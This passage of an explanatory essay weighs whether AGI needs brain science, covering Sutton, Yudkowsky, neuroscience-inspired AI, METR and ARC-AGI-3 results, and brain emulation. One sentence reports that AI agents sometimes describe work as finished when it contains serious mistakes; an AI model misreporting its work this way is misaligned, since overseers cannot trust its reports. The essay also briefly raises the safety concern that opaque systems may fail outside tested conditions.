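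Byrnes's reply to the problem of the missing specification is weaker. He expects researchers to find the cortical algorithm by combining knowledge of useful algorithms, neuroscience and behaviour, perhaps within a few decades, but he calls this a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling". If Marblestone is right that inborn signals steer what the cortex learns, builders may also need some of the messy part Byrnes hopes to leave out. His argument does establish that neuroscientists can be right to expect centuries of work on the brain without AGI having to wait for them. But the examples of the lobster and the circuit don't show how much less work AGI needs.

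### The Bitter Lesson

Byrnes would still look to the brain for a learning algorithm. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and a founder of reinforcement learning (in which a program learns from rewards), argued from the history of AI that researchers should stop building their ideas about thinking into machines at all. In Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, he gives four cases:

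- The computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search through possible moves. Most computer-chess researchers had been trying to encode a human understanding of the game, and they were dismayed.
- In Go the same thing happened about twenty years later, with the addition that programs learned to judge positions by playing themselves.
- In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, some entrants programmed in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Statistical methods that did much more computation beat them, and deep learning later went further the same way.
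- Early vision programs looked for edges and simple solid shapes because researchers believed that seeing worked like that. Neural networks that learned their own features from images did much better.

Sutton's explanation is the falling price of computing. Over the few years of a research project, computing power seems roughly fixed, so hand-coding knowledge is the obvious way to improve a program. But in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast interview, he assumes that the computing power a fixed budget buys doubles every eighteen months, which makes it about a hundred times greater after a decade. Methods based on search or learning can use the extra computation, while a hand-written rule about edges can't and may get in the way of methods that could.

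Sutton adds that the contents of minds are too complex to write down. His examples of what researchers should not build in are space, objects, multiple agents and symmetries. Marcus's list of what they *should* build in also includes objects and places, so the two disagree about almost the same things. Sutton would build in only the methods that let a machine discover such structure itself.

But none of the losing programs in Sutton's four cases was based on how neurons learn. They contained what chess players and phoneticians knew, or what researchers believed about their own thinking. The cases count against Marcus more than against a neuroscientist looking for the brain's learning algorithm, since that algorithm would be a general method of the kind Sutton wants.

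The winning programs also had some built-in structure. Sutton notes that modern vision networks keep convolution, in which the network applies the same small filter at every point of the picture. People chose that design, which derives partly from studies of the visual cortex in cats. Sutton also picked his four fields knowing how they had turned out, and he didn't count the general methods that failed despite getting more computation. His essay is a good guide to which of two working methods will do better in the long run, but it helps less with finding a general method that nobody has invented yet.

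Sutton accepts some of this. He told the Sequoia Capital interviewers that AI does need sophisticated algorithms, provided they improve with more computation, and that prior knowledge and learning should complement each other. But he complains that in practice researchers become attached to the knowledge and neglect the learning.

Sutton does not see the essay as a case for ever larger language models, though many readers do. In a September 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*, Patel asked him whether such models were an example of the lesson. Sutton said that they clearly use massive computation but also build in human knowledge, because they learn from text that people wrote. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of a method that relied on human knowledge and was surpassed. He also objected that predicting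 text is not a goal, so there is no standard by which a model's answers could be right or wrong, and that a model does not learn from what it encounters in use.

Patel replied that developers already use reinforcement learning to train language models on mathematics, and that learning from experience might be built on such models. Sutton granted that a model can have the goal of finding a proof, but he thought the physical world was different because a machine has to learn its rules first. He also granted that starting from human knowledge and adding scalable learning could work in principle, but said it had always turned out badly because people get locked into relying on human knowledge. This objection depends on researchers' habits, which could change.

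By 2026 Sutton was calling language models both a positive and a negative example of the lesson. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) describes the alternative he presented at MIT, an architecture called OaK ("options and knowledge"). An OaK agent would set itself small problems, learn to solve each, and learn to predict the results of using each solution. Sutton illustrated this with a video of a baby moving from toy to toy. He admitted he had no large-scale example, because neural networks that keep learning tend to forget old knowledge or lose the ability to acquire more.

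Two months later Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed launched a company, Oak Lab, to work on the problem. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* quotes him as calling current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and in need of fundamentally new ideas. His criticism does little to support Allen and Greaves, because he objects that language models depend too much on what people already know, and he is not waiting for neuroscience to supply the new ideas. He does take animals seriously as learners, and told Patel that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

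### Yudkowsky's case for understanding the parts

Sutton told his MIT audience that the core of an AGI might fit into about five pages of code. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, called hopes like that "physics envy", the search for one simple process that will explain intelligence as a few equations explain the motion of the planets. He blamed it for most of AI's failures up to then. In his view, human intelligence is a "supersystem" of specialised parts that depend on one another, much as the body can't function without the heart.

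Yudkowsky called evolution "a useful inspiration but a dangerous template", and did not conclude that engineers should copy the human design. Evolution can't plan ahead, so every part of the brain had to be useful for some other reason before general intelligence existed. Human designers can add several parts at once because they know what the parts will do together. They could therefore start with a crude but complete set and use its intelligence, however limited, to help build the rest, which is the idea behind seed AI. The brain also runs on slow cells and evolved for the lives of hunter-gatherers, and engineers don't need to reproduce either limitation in a machine.

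Yudkowsky thought designers had to understand what each part of a mind does for the others. He proposed five levels of organisation: code, the senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. Early AI researchers had left out the senses because they assumed reasoning doesn't need them. Yudkowsky thought they should first have worked out what the senses contribute to human thinking, then looked for something simpler that could contribute the same. He admitted that the failure of AI without senses proves little by itself, since AI without two legs had also failed.

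A designer who left face recognition out of an AI, thinking it a quirk of a social species, might lose a more general ability without realising it. Evidence from patients with brain damage suggested that the tissue used to recognise faces also helps people acquire fine visual expertise in general. This part of Yudkowsky's argument depends more on cognitive science than on cell biology.

His distrust of methods that work without being understood follows from the same view. He wrote that knowing neurons produce intelligence explains it about as well as knowing a bicycle is made of atoms explains how to build one. Neural networks and artificial evolution had become popular because each can run without the other parts of a mind. They can be trained on any problem that small improvements can solve with the available computing power, but he denied that this made them generally intelligent. A builder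 who doesn't know what each part is for can't tell what is missing when the system falls short.

Thompson's circuit illustrates another reason for distrust, which became more prominent in Yudkowsky's later writing on safety. The search selected for good behaviour only under the conditions it tested. The finished circuit worked perfectly across the ten-degree range of temperatures during the experiment, but its output began to flicker when Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. He could look for such faults by varying the temperature, but the builders of an AI that nobody understands may not know which conditions to vary.

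The obvious objection to Yudkowsky's paper is that it underrated what one general method can do with enough computation. His wording allows for this, because he said that such methods succeed when the problem is easy enough *relative to available computing power*, which has grown enormously since 2002. A trained network might also develop specialised parts that nobody designed. In that case, a mind could need many cooperating parts, as Yudkowsky argued, without its builders having to know what they are.

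Sutton and Yudkowsky both start from the premise that the contents of a mind are extremely complex. Sutton infers that people should leave all this complexity to search and learning. Yudkowsky inferred that people have to supply much of it, because a learner without the right parts would never start learning. He offered no way to calculate how much, and Sutton's history of chess and speech recognition doesn't provide one either. Every program in that history had a narrower job than an AGI would.

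### "Not needed" is a different claim from "not useful"

People who say that AGI does not need a theory of the brain are claiming that there is at least one way to build it without one. Brain research could still be useful without being necessary if it helped people build AGI sooner or more cheaply, for example by saving twenty years of trial and error.

Sutton accepts the first claim but thinks there is something to learn from brains. He told the Sequoia Capital interviewers that animal learning is a source of inspiration but not a constraint. Byrnes goes further and expects that the people who find the right algorithm will have studied neuroscience. He says psychological experiments alone are hard to interpret because adults mostly display what they have learned and infants mostly display what is innate, while AGI builders want to know about the learning algorithm.

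An AGI could be far less energy-efficient than the brain and still be worth running. Byrnes estimated that a computer could be about 10,000 times less efficient before its electricity cost as much per hour as his local minimum wage. A human brain uses roughly 20 watts, so the computer could use about 200 kilowatts. Sutton still thinks the brain has something to offer on energy use. According to Nichols (2026), in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, Oak Lab hopes one day to build an agent that runs on 20 watts. 金 (2026) reported in *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*, an interview for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that Sutton wants more brain-like computing, in which many units work in parallel and data stay where they are instead of travelling to and from a processor.

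## Do today's AI systems settle whether brain science is needed?

Allen and Greaves wrote in 2011 that nobody could write the software for a superhuman intelligence without first understanding human cognition. Companies have since built systems that solve research-level mathematics problems and write long computer programs, although neuroscientists still can't explain how a brain does either. Those abilities therefore didn't require a full account of the brain. Allen and Greaves could still be right about AGI, since nobody has shown that any system matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks, and the missing abilities may require brain science. The answer also depends on how much brain science went into existing systems.

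### What current AI owes to brain research

Demis Hassabis, who trained as a neuroscientist and co-founded DeepMind, thinks neuroscience has contributed a lot to AI and that this is often forgotten. *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017) starts with Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who described networks of artificial neurons in the 1940s. An artificial neuron multiplies each input by an adjustable weight, adds the results, and passes the total through a simple function. In 1958, Frank Rosenblatt proposed how a network of these neurons might learn from corrections. Today's largest models still consist mostly of similar units.

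Vision research gave AI a more specific design idea. Starting in 1959, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel published recordings from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. Some cells responded to an edge at a particular place and angle. Others responded to an edge at that angle anywhere in a small area, as if they were pooling signals from the first group. In 1980, Kunihiko Fukushima built a network with alternating layers of filtering and pooling. LeCun trained one with a similar layout in 1989, and networks of this type became the dominant approach to image recognition after 2012.

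In reinforcement learning, ideas travelled in both directions. Sutton and his colleague Andrew Barto wanted to explain an effect that psychologists had found in animals. A dog that has learned that a bell means food, and then learns that a light comes before the bell, will salivate at the light, even if food never directly followed the light. Their method, temporal-difference learning, accounts for this by comparing each prediction with the next one instead of waiting for the reward. Leaving out a discount for delay, the rule is:

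new value = old value + α × (reward + next value − old value)

Suppose the bell has a value of 1, the light has a value of 0, and the learning rate α is 0.1. The first time the bell follows the light, no food has arrived yet, so the light's value becomes 0 + 0.1 × (0 + 1 − 0) = 0.1. The second time, it becomes 0.19. In the 1990s, neuroscientists found that dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire in a pattern that closely resembles the term in brackets, and the algorithm helped them interpret their recordings. But Sutton and Barto had started from animal behaviour. Hassabis and colleagues count psychology as part of neuroscience, which makes neuroscience's contribution to AI look larger, because conditioning was discovered without examining the brain.

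Backpropagation, the algorithm that trains nearly all of these networks, fits the brain less well. It calculates how much each weight contributed to an error by passing the error back through the network's layers. In its usual form, it needs backward connections that exactly mirror the forward ones, which mammalian brains don't have. It also changes each weight in response to errors many layers away, whereas the strength of a synapse depends mainly on the activity of the two neurons it joins. Later work weakened both objections. Researchers found that networks can still learn when the backward connections are random and fixed, so the brain may do something similar. By then, engineers had been using backpropagation for decades without knowing whether the brain did anything like it.

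In 2017, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind current language models. A transformer compares each word in a passage with the others and gathers information from the ones that match best, a step called "attention". In a review published the same year, Hassabis and colleagues trace earlier forms of machine attention to studies of how primates examine one part of a scene after another. A transformer weighs many words at once, so the resemblance is loose. Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word in a vast amount of text, so they depend heavily on text that human brains produced but hardly at all on the study of brains.

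Hassabis and colleagues admit that neuroscience has rarely given AI a complete solution, and they call biological plausibility "a guide, not a strict requirement". But they expected ideas from neuroscience to become "increasingly indispensable". One recent example was DeepMind's Atari-playing program, which stored its experiences and replayed them during training, an idea from theories about how the hippocampus helps train the cortex. The findings that language models rely on most, however, are decades old and fairly coarse, such as the idea of a unit that adds up weighted inputs. Nobody knows whether engineers would have thought of them without biology, but these findings fall far short of an account of how the brain thinks.

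### What the systems can do

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures them by the length of the tasks they can finish. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR times people on a set of tasks, runs each model about eight times on each task, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the time people took. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

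Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the horizon for software tasks as about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR's margin of error for the last figure ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set and there was little left to show where it would fail.

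A model with a horizon of twelve hours can't work reliably for twelve hours. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives two figures for that model, from December 2025: 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success, but only 27 minutes at 80%. A curve of this type has the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and k is the steepness. The two figures imply that k is about 0.58. If the curve holds for shorter tasks, the model would succeed 95% of the time only on tasks of about two minutes. METR moved to a new set of tasks the following month. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, and the results mostly stayed within the earlier margins of error.

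Models do much worse on the work that AI companies give them than benchmarks suggest. OpenAI and Google have both published how often their agents finish tasks for their own staff. From these figures, Naam calculated in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026) that the agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen minutes at OpenAI, even after he raised OpenAI's figure to allow for vague instructions and faulty tools. Extrapolations from benchmarks imply tasks 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Part of the gap comes from how METR measures human time. Its testers were skilled programmers, and a specialist in the particular problem might be up to ten times faster. Correcting for a tenfold difference would still leave a three- or fourfold gap.

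OpenAI's agents are improving at longer tasks too. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that the share of these tasks completed without help rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. These are the company's own estimates, and its researchers still find serious mistakes in work that agents report as finished.

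Models are weakest at tasks that require judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a new round of evaluations that METR published in November 2026. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises two of the open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In the other, models had to score philosophical arguments, and did so less well than people.

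One explanation, which has little to do with brains, is that reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer automatically, as it can in coding and mathematics. Nobody has an automatic check for a good research idea. But people develop judgement from sparse and late feedback, and if Marblestone is right about inborn reward signals, neuroscientists might be able to explain how.

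Mathematics shows how quickly AI can improve when answers are easy to check. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from the research group Epoch AI. The best score was about 5% when the set appeared in July 2025, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Epoch AI later corrected many faulty problems and left 43 in the set. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had scored 98%, solving all but one. The changes to the set make the two scores hard to compare exactly, but they can't explain a rise that large.

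The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 is the most relevant test for the dispute about the brain because it measures learning. Players enter unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions and have to work out both the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve every game. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that shows the model each position and sends its moves back to the game.

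| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compresses long histories so they still fit. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had shown the effect of these two changes in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Many reports then compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the comparison exaggerates the progress between the two models.

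ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the fair figure for comparing companies, since every model uses the same harness. The higher score is also reasonable to use when comparing models with people, because a person playing one of these games remembers her reasoning between moves and doesn't have to reconstruct it from notes.

About 500 members of the public played the games before the launch. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines, but no longer does.

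ARC Prize does not call Astra an AGI, which it defines as a system that can learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. The games are small, have fixed rules, and always have a definite goal. Models score lower on messier tests. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes GDPx, a November 2026 test made up of realistic assignments of up to eight hours in eleven fields. The best model completed 12% of the work, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. One finance task requires searching about 2,000 files on a company takeover for the relevant facts.

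### What critics say is missing

People usually learn from their mistakes at work, but a language model's weights normally stay fixed once it is in use. It can learn within a conversation but doesn't carry the lesson into the next one unless someone saves it. Simply continuing to train the model makes it forget old knowledge, the same problem that held back Sutton's OaK. In 2017, DeepMind researchers reduced this forgetting by slowing changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, an idea they took from evidence that some synapses become harder to change after learning. Neuroscience suggested this remedy, but the problem is still unsolved, which is partly why Sutton's new company exists.

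Meanwhile, engineers have found ways around it. Astra's two scores differed only because of what the model could carry forward, and nobody needed a theory of human memory to close the gap. In the same way, good notes and a way to search them might replace what an employee learns in the first week. They seem less likely to replace years of practice, because much of what people learn that way is hard to write down.

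Critics also complain that models need far too much data. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train language models on a child-sized amount of text, estimate that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of thirteen. Meta trained its 2024 Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of words. That is roughly 11 trillion words, about a hundred thousand times as many as the child hears.

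The comparison is not quite fair to either side, because the child also sees and touches things and starts with a brain that evolution shaped, while the model ends up knowing some chemistry, a lot of law and dozens of languages. Learning speed also depends heavily on how well the learner's inductive bias suits the task. Carvalho and Lampinen (2025), in *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science*, cite experiments in which mice needed about 10,000 trials to reach 67% accuracy on a standard two-choice test, but only about ten rewards to find an efficient route through a 63-junction maze that resembled a natural burrow.

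OpenAI may have needed an enormous amount of data to train Astra, but on ARC-AGI-3 the trained model learned unfamiliar games from less experience than most people needed. An AGI could likewise need inefficient training only once and then learn new tasks quickly. Inefficient training is therefore a weaker reason to copy the brain's learning algorithm than it seems, at least where data is plentiful.

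Data is much scarcer for physical skills. People have written trillions of words, but nobody has recorded touch on a comparable scale, such as how a wet plate feels just before it slips. METR's software tasks, FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3 all take place on a computer, so good scores on them are weak evidence that a machine could work in a kitchen. Simulation can provide more practice. Hassabis and colleagues cite a network that learned with a simulated robot arm and then needed much less training on a real one. It's unclear whether this can be scaled up to ordinary housework. It's also debatable how much manual skill AGI requires, since the usual definition covers only *cognitive* tasks.

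LeCun has long argued that machines need to learn how the physical world behaves. In September 2026, the French outlet Alliancy reported that he still considers language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. But he wants a different kind of learning system, which engineers could build without first explaining the brain. The same month, Marcus denied that Astra was an AGI, according to the Spanish newspaper Expansión. ARC Prize's caution supports him on that narrow point.

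Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has partly changed his mind about current AI. Twyman recounts in *Daily AI Report from D.C* that in October 2025 Karpathy was dismissive of it and expected AGI to take another decade. By December, new coding agents had impressed him so much that he compared their effect on programming to a magnitude 9 earthquake. But this comparison was only about programming, and he could make it while still expecting AGI to take a decade.

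Later results have undercut some older doubts about AI. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn in 1988, and Marcus in 1998, argued that neural networks could not solve certain problems because these require explicit symbols and rules with variables. Hassabis and colleagues report that by 2016 a network with an external memory had learned to solve problems of this type, such as finding the shortest route on an underground map. Allen and Greaves dismissed building AI from scratch because AI research in 2011 was far from the goal and was not improving exponentially. METR's horizons have grown roughly exponentially for years, so the second of these reasons no longer holds for software tasks. It is harder to say how far the field still has to go, especially on work that can't be marked automatically.

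### Brain-like structure that nobody designed

Trained networks sometimes end up resembling brains in ways their builders didn't plan. Carvalho and Lampinen note that both vision models and language models develop internal representations that capture many features of those in the brain. A typical study of language works like this:

1. Researchers record people's brain activity while they read or listen to sentences.
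2. They feed the same sentences to a language model and record its internal activity.
3. They fit a simple formula that predicts the first set of recordings from the second, using only some of the sentences.
4. They test the formula on the remaining sentences.

The predictions are often surprisingly good. In 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared dozens of language models in this way and found that those better at predicting the next word were generally better at predicting brain activity too.

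Critics doubt that a network must work like the brain just because it predicts brain activity well. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argue that a network may recognise objects by texture, while people mostly use shape. Shape and texture go together in ordinary photographs, where things shaped like cats usually have fur, so the network could predict brain activity without relying on shape as people do. A study that uses only ordinary photographs doesn't separate the two, but experimenters can do so by showing, for example, a cat with an elephant's skin.

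Timing can also distort the results of language studies, because brain activity changes slowly and neighbouring moments in a recording look alike. Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues showed in 2024 that if researchers put neighbouring moments into both the fitting set and the test set, a crude measure of closeness in time can beat a language model at predicting brain activity. Some of the reported resemblance is therefore an artefact, though researchers can avoid this mistake by testing on whole passages left out of the fitting set.

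Changing a model's internal activity and observing the effects gives stronger evidence. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) reports an experiment of this kind on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper draws on global workspace theory, from neuroscience. It holds that most of the brain's processing happens in separate specialised systems. According to the theory, a small amount of information enters a shared "workspace", where many of those systems can use it, and this is the information that people can report and reason with.

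Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in the model's internal activity would affect its chance of producing each word, now or later, averaged over a thousand prompts. It gives a short list of words the model is ready to produce but may never produce. When Gurnee and colleagues told the model to work out 3² − 2 while writing an unrelated sentence, the lens showed 9 and then 7, although neither number appeared in the sentence.

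The researchers then replaced the model's internal representation of "Spanish" with "French" while it was reading Spanish text. The model answered "French" when asked which language it was reading, and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello. But when it was continuing the text, it still wrote in Spanish. Anthropic reports that when the researchers suppressed these representations, the model could still hold a normal conversation but lost its more demanding reasoning. The representations therefore have a specific function, which a study that only predicts brain activity could not have shown.

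Anthropic invited outside scientists to comment. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, were impressed that the structure had emerged from training even though neither the network's design nor its training objective required it. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they and their colleagues suggest that a workspace may be a general solution to flexible thinking that both brains and machines arrive at. Dehaene and Naccache have an obvious interest in their theory doing well, but the commentary also includes a partial replication on a different model by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind.

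The match with the brain is far from complete. In the brain, signals circulate and keep the contents of the workspace active, whereas a transformer passes information through its layers in one direction for each word it produces. The model's workspace also seems to hold more, perhaps six distinct ideas at once, compared with three or four items in human working memory. Gurnee and colleagues say the model's workspace has many of the functions of the brain's but only some of its architecture. They take no position on whether the model has experiences.

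This counts against Allen and Greaves more than for them. Even if a workspace is necessary for general intelligence, Claude's builders got one without designing it. They chose a network and a training objective, and the workspace developed during training because it was useful. Researchers drew on neuroscience afterwards, to decide what to look for when they studied what they had built. That could make AI safer or easier to improve, but it isn't the same as supplying the design.

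AI systems can also help explain the brain, even when nobody designed them as theories of it. Carvalho and Lampinen describe a long dispute about whether a region deep in the brain's temporal lobe helps people spot the odd one out in a set of pictures. Experiments had given conflicting results. Tyler Bonnen and colleagues ran the original pictures through a trained vision network and found that people needed the region only for the sets in which the network could not pick out the odd one. The earlier experimenters had all called their pictures "complex" but had meant different things by it.

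Language models might have copied some of their brain-like structure from human writing, which reflects how people hold ideas in mind and combine them, without having discovered a general solution. Their builders still wouldn't have needed a theory of the brain, but they would have depended on a huge supply of human-written examples, which don't extend beyond human knowledge. Researchers could test this explanation by looking for a workspace in a system that had learned to reason by trial and error, without training on human writing.

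## Could a brain be copied into software without being understood?

Trained networks sometimes come to resemble brains by accident, but brain emulation tries to copy the brain deliberately and in far more detail. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), written after a 2007 workshop in Oxford, sets out a plan for doing this.

Sandberg and Bostrom call a model a simulation if it matches only the outward results, and an emulation if it also reproduces the causes inside the brain at some chosen level of detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate the diarist's style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood event she never wrote down, it would probably make something up. An emulation would have her memory of the event, unless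 she had forgotten it.

Sandberg and Bostrom's main hypothesis is that builders can copy a brain using only a database of its parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. They don't need to know why a piece of cortex is organised as it is. If certain rhythms in the cortex matter for thought, a correct model of the cells will produce those rhythms even if the builders don't know about them.

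### From tissue to a running program

The procedure has five steps, and they differ a lot in how much the people doing them must understand.

1. Technicians fix a dead brain with chemicals so that its fine structure doesn't decay, then stain it and slice it. They need no theory of thought, but they do need to know which structures and molecules matter, because they can't recover anything the chemicals destroy.
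2. Microscopes photograph every slice. The workshop's consensus was that each picture element should measure 5 by 5 nanometres, in slices 50 nanometres thick. A brain 14 centimetres long would make 2.8 million slices. This step is measurement on an enormous scale.
3. Software aligns the pictures, follows each nerve fibre from slice to slice and marks the synapses, and people correct its mistakes. They have to recognise a synapse when they see one, but they can trace a circuit without knowing what it does. The result is a wiring diagram, or "connectome".
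4. Researchers estimate how each cell and synapse behaves: how easily the cell fires, how strongly the synapse acts on the next cell, and how it changes with use. Pictures show only shapes, so somebody must already have learned from living tissue how to predict behaviour from shape and chemistry.
5. A computer runs the model and connects it to a simulated or robotic body in some environment. The builders have to know how nerve signals move muscles and how the senses encode light, sound and touch.

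A brain emulation would need a body too. Sandberg and Bostrom cite evidence that people deprived of sensation or movement develop mental deficits within days. The spinal cord also stores some learned control of movement. If the builders scanned only the brain and attached a standard cord, the emulation might spend months of its own time relearning how to move.

The fourth step depends on how much detail the model must include, which nobody knows. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels, from abstract modules of thought down to quantum physics. The lower levels take far more computing power but less understanding, because scientists know the mechanics of molecules much better than they know what a brain region computes. Most of the workshop's participants guessed that levels four to six would be enough. These run from networks of spiking neurons to the concentrations of chemicals inside the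 cells.

Brain emulation assumes *scale separation*, which means that below some level, the finer details don't affect what happens above. For example, a computer program gives the same answer whatever the individual electrons do. Turbulent fluids lack this property, so nobody can predict the large swirls without modelling the small ones. If brains also lack it at every level, emulation is infeasible. Researchers could test this by modelling a small brain circuit at several levels of detail and checking at which level the model stops behaving like the real one.

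Sandberg and Bostrom admit that builders would need *some* understanding of brain function to know which data to collect and whether the emulation works. But emulation relies on a very detailed description of brain tissue (Marr's implementation level) instead of a theory of what the brain computes and by what procedure (his computational and algorithmic levels).

### What a wiring diagram leaves out

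A connectome can be written as a table of how many synapses each neuron makes onto every other. Suppose neuron A has 40 excitatory synapses onto neuron C, neuron B has 20 inhibitory ones, and C fires when its input reaches 7 units. If A and B fire together and each synapse counts for 0.25 units, C receives (40 − 20) × 0.25 = 5 units and does not fire. With the same wiring, if each synapse counts for 0.4 units, C receives 8 and fires.

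Nearly all connectomes come from electron microscopes, which reveal little about the receptors and ion channels that set the strength of each connection. Neurons also release chemicals that drift away from the synapse and act on cells they aren't connected to. A scan captures the brain at only one moment, so it may show that a synapse is large, but not what made it grow or what would make it shrink. An emulation without the rules for how synapses change might hold a conversation like the original person but never learn anything new.

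The roundworm *C. elegans* suggests that knowing a brain's wiring is not enough to copy it. The worm is a millimetre long and has 302 neurons by the usual count. In 1986, after about fifteen years of work, John White and colleagues published its wiring, which they had pieced together from slices of several worms. Decades later, nobody has produced a complete virtual worm.

OpenWorm, a collaborative project that started in 2011, has produced a simulated worm that crawls. But researchers had measured only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the project borrowed values from other species. In the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, the neurons send signals to the body but receive no sensory feedback. BAAIWorm, a model from 2024, includes that feedback and reproduces the worm's zigzag crawl. Real worms also search for food in stages, sleep, and learn to avoid smells that they associate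 with harm, and no model yet reproduces all of these behaviors.

In 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues tested how well the wiring predicts the signals. They used light to activate neurons in living worms and recorded which others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often flowed differently from what the anatomy predicted, because of chemicals acting outside the synapses. Other researchers have matched 461 pairs of signalling molecules and receptors in the worm, and the wiring diagram shows none of them.

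Researchers can fill such gaps by recording from living animals, at least small ones. But nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once with single-cell resolution, and in mammals physical limits may prevent it for a long time. Researchers can take as long as they need to scan a dead brain. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want researchers to learn how structure predicts function in worms, fish and flies, then apply what they learn to scans of larger brains. They say that inferring function from structure is an unsolved problem. Solving it would take a lot of scientific understanding of cells and synapses, but not necessarily of thought.

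### What the virtual flies reproduce

The fruit fly offers better evidence that wiring can supply much of what a brain model needs. In October 2024, the FlyWire Consortium published the first complete connectome of an adult fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and over 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a running model by about the simplest method possible. Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that Shiu's team gave every neuron the same threshold and timing. They set the strength of each connection to its number of synapses, with a plus or minus sign, multiplied by a single constant they found by trial and error.

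With its sugar-sensing neurons activated, the model correctly predicted which other neurons respond to tastes and which ones a fly needs to start feeding. That is impressive given that it used almost no measurements of individual cells. But fly brains are highly uniform, and their wiring determines much of their behavior. More depends on learning in the mammalian cortex, so the same shortcut may not work there.

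In March 2026, the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks, grooms itself and eats, and its chief executive announced that the company had "uploaded a fruit fly". Eon's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how it works. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons in Shiu's model, which runs for 15 milliseconds. The program then reads a few of the more than a thousand neurons that carry commands from a fly's brain to its body, and converts their activity into instructions such as "turn" or "groom". Controllers trained in advance to imitate flies carry out the movements, which change what the fly senses, and the cycle repeats.

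Eon's engineers set by hand how strongly each of these neurons affects, for example, turning speed. The striking visual system activity in the video is, by their own account, "somewhat decorative" and hardly affects behaviour. The model also largely leaves out learning, hormones and hunger.

*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* objects that a script with three rules (groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk forward) would have produced much the same video. A real fly uses about 15,000 neurons in its nerve cord, the equivalent of a spinal cord, to turn commands into leg movements, and Eon's fly has none of them. The objection is right, because once a simulated body can walk, almost any source of commands will make it look like a fly. The virtual fly in Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* walks and flies realistically under the control of a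 network trained on recordings of real flies, without a connectome.

Shiu's 2024 model predicted the activity and roles of neurons, and it had no body to move. Yet Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* reported that the model predicted the simulated fly's movements with 95% accuracy.

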